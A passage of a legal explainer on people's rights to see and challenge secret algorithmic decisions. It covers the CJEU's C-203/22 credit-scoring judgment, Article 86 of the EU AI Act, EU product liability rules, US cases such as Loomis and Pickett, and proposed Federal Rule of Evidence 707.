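Getting the reasons can be harder. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the firm could argue that its adviser made this one. That argument is weak if the adviser almost always follows the model, as the SCHUFA judgment showed. EU investment rules also require a firm that advises a retail client to state in writing how the advice suits the client's goals and ability to bear losses. If the firm can't explain why 70 percent suits a 61-year-old, it shouldn't have given the advice. It can write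 this statement without revealing any of the vendor's secrets.

The client can then compare the documents. Suppose the firm's letter describes the client as "cautious", and its brochure suggests at most 30 percent in shares for cautious clients. The brochure might be out of date, so this doesn't prove that 70 percent is wrong. But the two documents can't both be right about this client, and the client can find that conflict without seeing the model's code.

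If the firm withholds information, the client should ask which item it is withholding, why that item qualifies as a trade secret, what harm would come from showing it to this one client, and whether a summary would avoid that harm. A firm that says only "the algorithm is confidential" has answered none of these questions. A more careful firm might withhold how it scores the questionnaire but still tell the client that an earlier retirement date would have lowered the percentage. A regulator can also check a specific refusal much more easily.

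The right regulator depends on the complaint. A data protection authority can enforce the client's right to an explanation, and it can demand all the information it needs from the firm and from a vendor that processes data for the firm. It won't decide whether 70 percent was good advice, which is a question for a financial ombudsman or a court. Complaining to an authority may not suspend the time limit for suing, so the client should check that limit before waiting for a reply.

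### The €10 phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing anything more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019, finding that CK could not understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did little to explain the score.

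That judgment was final, but the company gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, this time over the enforcement.

The score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna Administrative Court saw this contradiction as a clear sign that the company's information was incorrect.

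The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items, and a fifth would let CK verify the others.

| Item the expert wanted disclosed | What CK could check with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the facts about her were right |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | Whether the parts produced the stated total |
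| The value she received for each factor | Which facts had lowered her score |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Whether correcting a fact would matter |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Whether the company had applied the rule consistently |

The last item could involve other people's data, and the formula was the company's most obvious secret. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much CK was entitled to see.

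### What the judges decided

The judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22 confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data so that the person can understand which data it used and how, because otherwise they could not effectively contest the result. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from this duty.

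Under paragraph 59, handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step of the calculation. Neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a scoring company estimates the probability *p* that a customer will pay as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = 2 − 0.9*m* + 0.1*y*.

Here *m* is the number of missed payments and *y* is the number of years at the current address. The company approves customers if *p* is at least 80 percent. A customer with one missed payment and one year at the address has *z* = 1.2 and *p* = 77 percent, so the company rejects the application. The formula is complete and correct, but most customers would learn nothing from it.

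More usefully, paragraph 62 suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, the company could tell the customer that *p* would have been 89 percent without the missed payment, or just over 80 percent after two more years at the same address. The formula would still be useful because an expert could use it to check whether those two statements were true.

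The judges also addressed the contradiction. If the company had failed to give CK the profile it sent to the phone operator, her right of access covered that profile. If the real assessment differed from the disclosed one, the company had to explain the difference. An affected person who finds a contradiction can therefore request the missing profile or an explanation.

Under paragraph 76 of the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges found this incompatible with EU law because the interests must be weighed case by case.

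### What the judgment leaves open

The judges did not adopt the expert's list or say how to weigh a company's interest in protecting a formula against a person's interest in checking it. Paragraph 59 says only that a formula is not a sufficient explanation. A company would be misreading it to argue that nobody needs the formula at all, but a court might still find that a list of variations protects the company's secret and serves the person well enough.

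It is also unclear who may attend a confidential inspection. In American terms, a judge who examines material privately conducts an "in camera" review, while a protective order lets the other side see the material but limits who may see it and how they may use it. If a judge reads a scoring formula alone, CK can't point out mistakes in it, and the judge may hear only the company's account of what it does.

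The EU's trade secrets directive is a possible model. In lawsuits over the theft or misuse of secrets, a court can restrict access to documents and hearings, but it must give access to at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Court of Justice did not extend this rule to requests for explanations. An affected person can still ask for something similar, such as access for an independent expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement, plus a summary without the secret passages.

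The judgment fits the advisory firm less well than it fits Dun & Bradstreet, which had both the duty to explain and the secrets. The firm must give its client the explanation but doesn't have the vendor's weights. It therefore needs a contract that obliges the vendor to cooperate if the authority asks for them.

In late 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, gave an early sign of how national courts will use the judgment. It was again hearing the woman's original case against the Hesse authority, and it found that SCHUFA had not explained her score well enough. One ruling by a court of first instance doesn't settle how much detail an explanation needs, but it shows that people can use the right against a large credit bureau.

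Time is a bigger problem than the wording of the law. More than five years passed between CK's victory in Vienna and the Luxembourg judgment, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would pursue such a small dispute for so long. The judgment is more useful to later claimants than to CK, because they can quote it in their first letter.

### A right to an explanation under the EU AI Act

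Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It applies even when an employee made the final decision, provided the institution based the decision on the system's output. They request the explanation from the institution, so a bank can't refer a refused applicant to the vendor instead.

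The right under Article 86 applies only to systems on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, excluding those listed under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws can create exceptions, and Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right.

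A bank could comply by telling an applicant that it refuses loans to people with a score below 600 unless their savings cover a year of payments, and that this applicant scored 570 and had savings to cover four months. The bank can give this explanation without knowing the vendor's formula, but the explanation would not tell the applicant why the score was 570. The GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case, is more useful for finding that out. The client with the share model probably gets nothing from Article 86, because investment advice is not on the list.

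Whether the article already applies is debatable. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before those rules were due to start. The new dates are in Article 113, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises.

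On one reading, the amendment postpones only the rules in Chapter III of the Act, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of vendors and institutions. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. On the other reading, the right in Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, so it can't apply until the rules that define them do, on 2 December 2027.

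The first reading follows the Act's structure more closely. The second avoids the awkward result of a bank having to explain a system before the vendor has to supply instructions for it. Someone refused a loan in the meantime should cite Article 86 as well as the GDPR, but shouldn't depend on Article 86. Even after December 2027, the exemption for systems already on the market could protect a bank that uses an old one, because it covers the system's users as well as its vendor.

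### When a secret system causes injury

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

If an app recommends ten times the right dose of insulin and the patient ends up in hospital, the patient normally has to prove the defect, the harm, and that one caused the other. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of software changes. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate. It can take measures to keep trade secrets confidential, but the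 manufacturer can't refuse to disclose evidence merely because it is secret. Where appropriate, the court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient make sense of the sixty-page validation report.

Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume that the product was defective:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
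- The patient shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies to very complex products. If the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its effect, even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect or the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the patient's phone had altered the recommended dose.

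Withholding test results may help a vendor in an ordinary lawsuit, but here the missing evidence counts against it. The vendor then has to decide whether its secret is worth more than the claim. The patient may win without learning how the model works.

The directive won't help the 61-year-old client, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are usually the only kind that bad investment advice causes. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A client who loses €25,000 in shares has to rely on investment law, the contract with the firm or a negligence claim, where national rules on evidence vary. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with similar disclosure rules for negligence claims involving high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

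### What four American courts let challengers see

In the United States, people who challenge secret algorithms have mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. This right doesn't apply to private advisory firms, but a client who sues one can still obtain documents through discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant material.

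In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and criminal records used to calculate them, but the vendor kept secret how it weighed those inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but not treat them as decisive, and that reports containing the scores must warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy.

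Checking the inputs would have revealed a conviction that belonged to someone else, but it could not have shown that the model gave too much weight to age. The warnings don't solve this problem either, because a judge who reads that the method is secret still doesn't know whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it.

Teachers in Houston got further in court in 2017. Their school district used a secret statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The district didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any individual teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, at a cost, and might have changed everyone else's scores.

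The federal judge let the due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. If a public body can't treat people fairly while relying on a secret model, it can stop using the model, and the vendor can keep the secret. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

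In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged cuts to their care budgets. The state set each person's budget with a formula that it at first refused to disclose, claiming it was a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs had the formula and the data behind it, they learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps. They could not have discovered this by checking a single person's inputs. In 2016 a federal judge found the method too unreliable to satisfy due process.

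*State v. Pickett* (2021) was a murder case in New Jersey. The prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The defence wanted its source code. The vendor, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection on strict terms, under which the defence's expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if secret material leaked. It also argued that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years. That figure assumes an expert who reads ten lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year:

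170,000 / (10 × 2,000) = 8.5 years.

An expert would more likely use software to find the relevant parts of the code. The appeals court ordered the prosecution to make the code and related documents available under a protective order. It considered whether the defence had a rational basis for the request, supported by expert testimony, how specific the request was, and how well a protective order could safeguard the vendor's property.

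| Case | At stake | What the challenger could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | A prison sentence | The scores and the facts entered | The sentence stood, with new warnings |
| Houston teachers | Jobs | Part of the code, through an expert | The claim could go to trial, and the district settled |
| K.W. | Care budgets | The formula and its development data | The judge found the method unreliable |
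| Pickett | A murder conviction | The source code, under a protective order | The appeals court ordered disclosure |

Challengers with more at stake did not necessarily get more access. Loomis faced years in prison but saw less than people contesting a care budget. The more successful challengers could point to a specific problem that the material would help them investigate. The Houston case shows why challengers should not ask only for code. Recalculating a score also requires the data and settings, and sometimes the records of everyone else in the system. A client who gets as far as a court order should first ask for the model version that produced the 70 percent, its settings, the logged inputs and the test results for people near retirement, and then for the source code.

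### Should the privilege exist in criminal trials?

A trade-secret privilege lets the owner of a secret withhold relevant evidence from a court case unless the other side shows a strong enough need for it. In 2018 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued that criminal courts should not recognise this privilege at all. Judges in civil cases regularly order companies to show trade secrets to direct competitors under protective orders, and a criminal defendant is much less likely than a competitor to use the secret in a rival business.

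Wexler also objects that the privilege may require defendants to explain exactly why they need something they have never seen. Vendors have an incentive to claim the privilege too broadly, and the defence can rarely show that they have done so. Wexler argues that trade-secret law protects businesses against unfair competition, which doesn't include testing evidence in a trial. Courts could still protect real secrets through protective orders.

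Vendors reply that a court order can't restore secrecy after a leak. Expert witnesses may also work for rivals, now or later, and will remember what they read. Cybergenetics and other makers of DNA software argue that reading code is a poor way to test a program. They say it is better to run the program on samples of known origin and count its mistakes, which they and independent laboratories have done in many studies. Companies might also stop selling to police laboratories if every defendant could demand the code.

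Testing is useful, but a validation study covers only the conditions that somebody chose to test. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's laboratory to show the code of its own DNA program, FST, to a defence expert, Nathan Adams. He found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without alerting the user. The defence had not learned of this function from tests of ordinary samples.

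The risk of leaks is a better reason for strict conditions than for refusing access. A court can exclude experts who work for competitors, keep the code on a computer without an internet connection, and punish a breach. Wexler has the better argument where someone's liberty depends on the result. But a protective order may forbid an expert who finds a fault from telling the next defendant, a drawback the debate can overlook. In the FST case, the judge lifted the order in 2017 after the news organisation ProPublica asked for the code, and anyone could then read it.

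### Proposed Rule 707

The American cases concern what a challenger may see. A related question is whether a court should admit the model's output as evidence. Suppose the client sues the advisory firm, and the firm has its adviser testify that a second secret model also rated 70 percent as suitable. The client can cross-examine the adviser about typing in the question, but not about how the model arrived at the answer.

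Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness who relies on AI to show that the method is reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply to non-expert witnesses. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

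The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would have applied the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. The party would have had to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

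The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received 59 written comments by the deadline. More than half supported some version of the rule, but only three supported it as published. Another 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many critics found "machine-generated" too broad, since it might cover faxes, emails and copies of a phone's contents. Others wanted a duty to warn the other side before trial. Some feared that the rule would backfire by giving parties a way to bring in AI opinions without an expert. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, praised the goal but warned that the text would let in more unreliable testimony.

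The sharpest disagreement was over whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said the rule "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, while some litigators warned that judges were already taking AI evidence at face value. One witness quoted in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 and found no case in which anyone had tried to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert. But federal public defenders told the committee that such evidence was already appearing in their cases.

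Both accounts could be true. Published decisions record only a small part of what happens in court, and a lawyer who doesn't recognise AI output won't object to it. The rule would also cover older kinds of AI, such as face recognition, which a search for generative AI would miss.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a revised draft that refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The members thought these changes would need new public comment, and they wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers first.

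The draft's explanatory note would help anyone facing a secret model. It tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the output can be reproduced. They should also ask whether independent evaluators had access and whether the opponent received information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. The party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert describe the training and show that validation studies found a low error rate. In the example, the firm would need evidence other than a sales brochure that the second model gave good advice to people near retirement.

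Bellin would prefer instead to extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them, to statements by AI. The existing exceptions would then help judges decide which outputs to admit. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Bellin's approach would have the advantage of using rules that trial lawyers already know, but someone would still have to decide what makes an AI statement reliable, which was the hard part of drafting Rule 707.

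The committee scheduled a meeting in Boston on 15 October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the accompanying symposium as a chance to decide whether the country needs the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving slowly towards shelving their work on AI. Before the autumn, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

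Until then, the person challenging the evidence has to raise the problem. The Justice Department's representative on the committee argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Law professor Andrea Roth pointed out that a judge can also let the output in through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability. The client's lawyer should therefore object before the trial, ask for an expert to cross-examine, and put the questions from the draft note to the judge.
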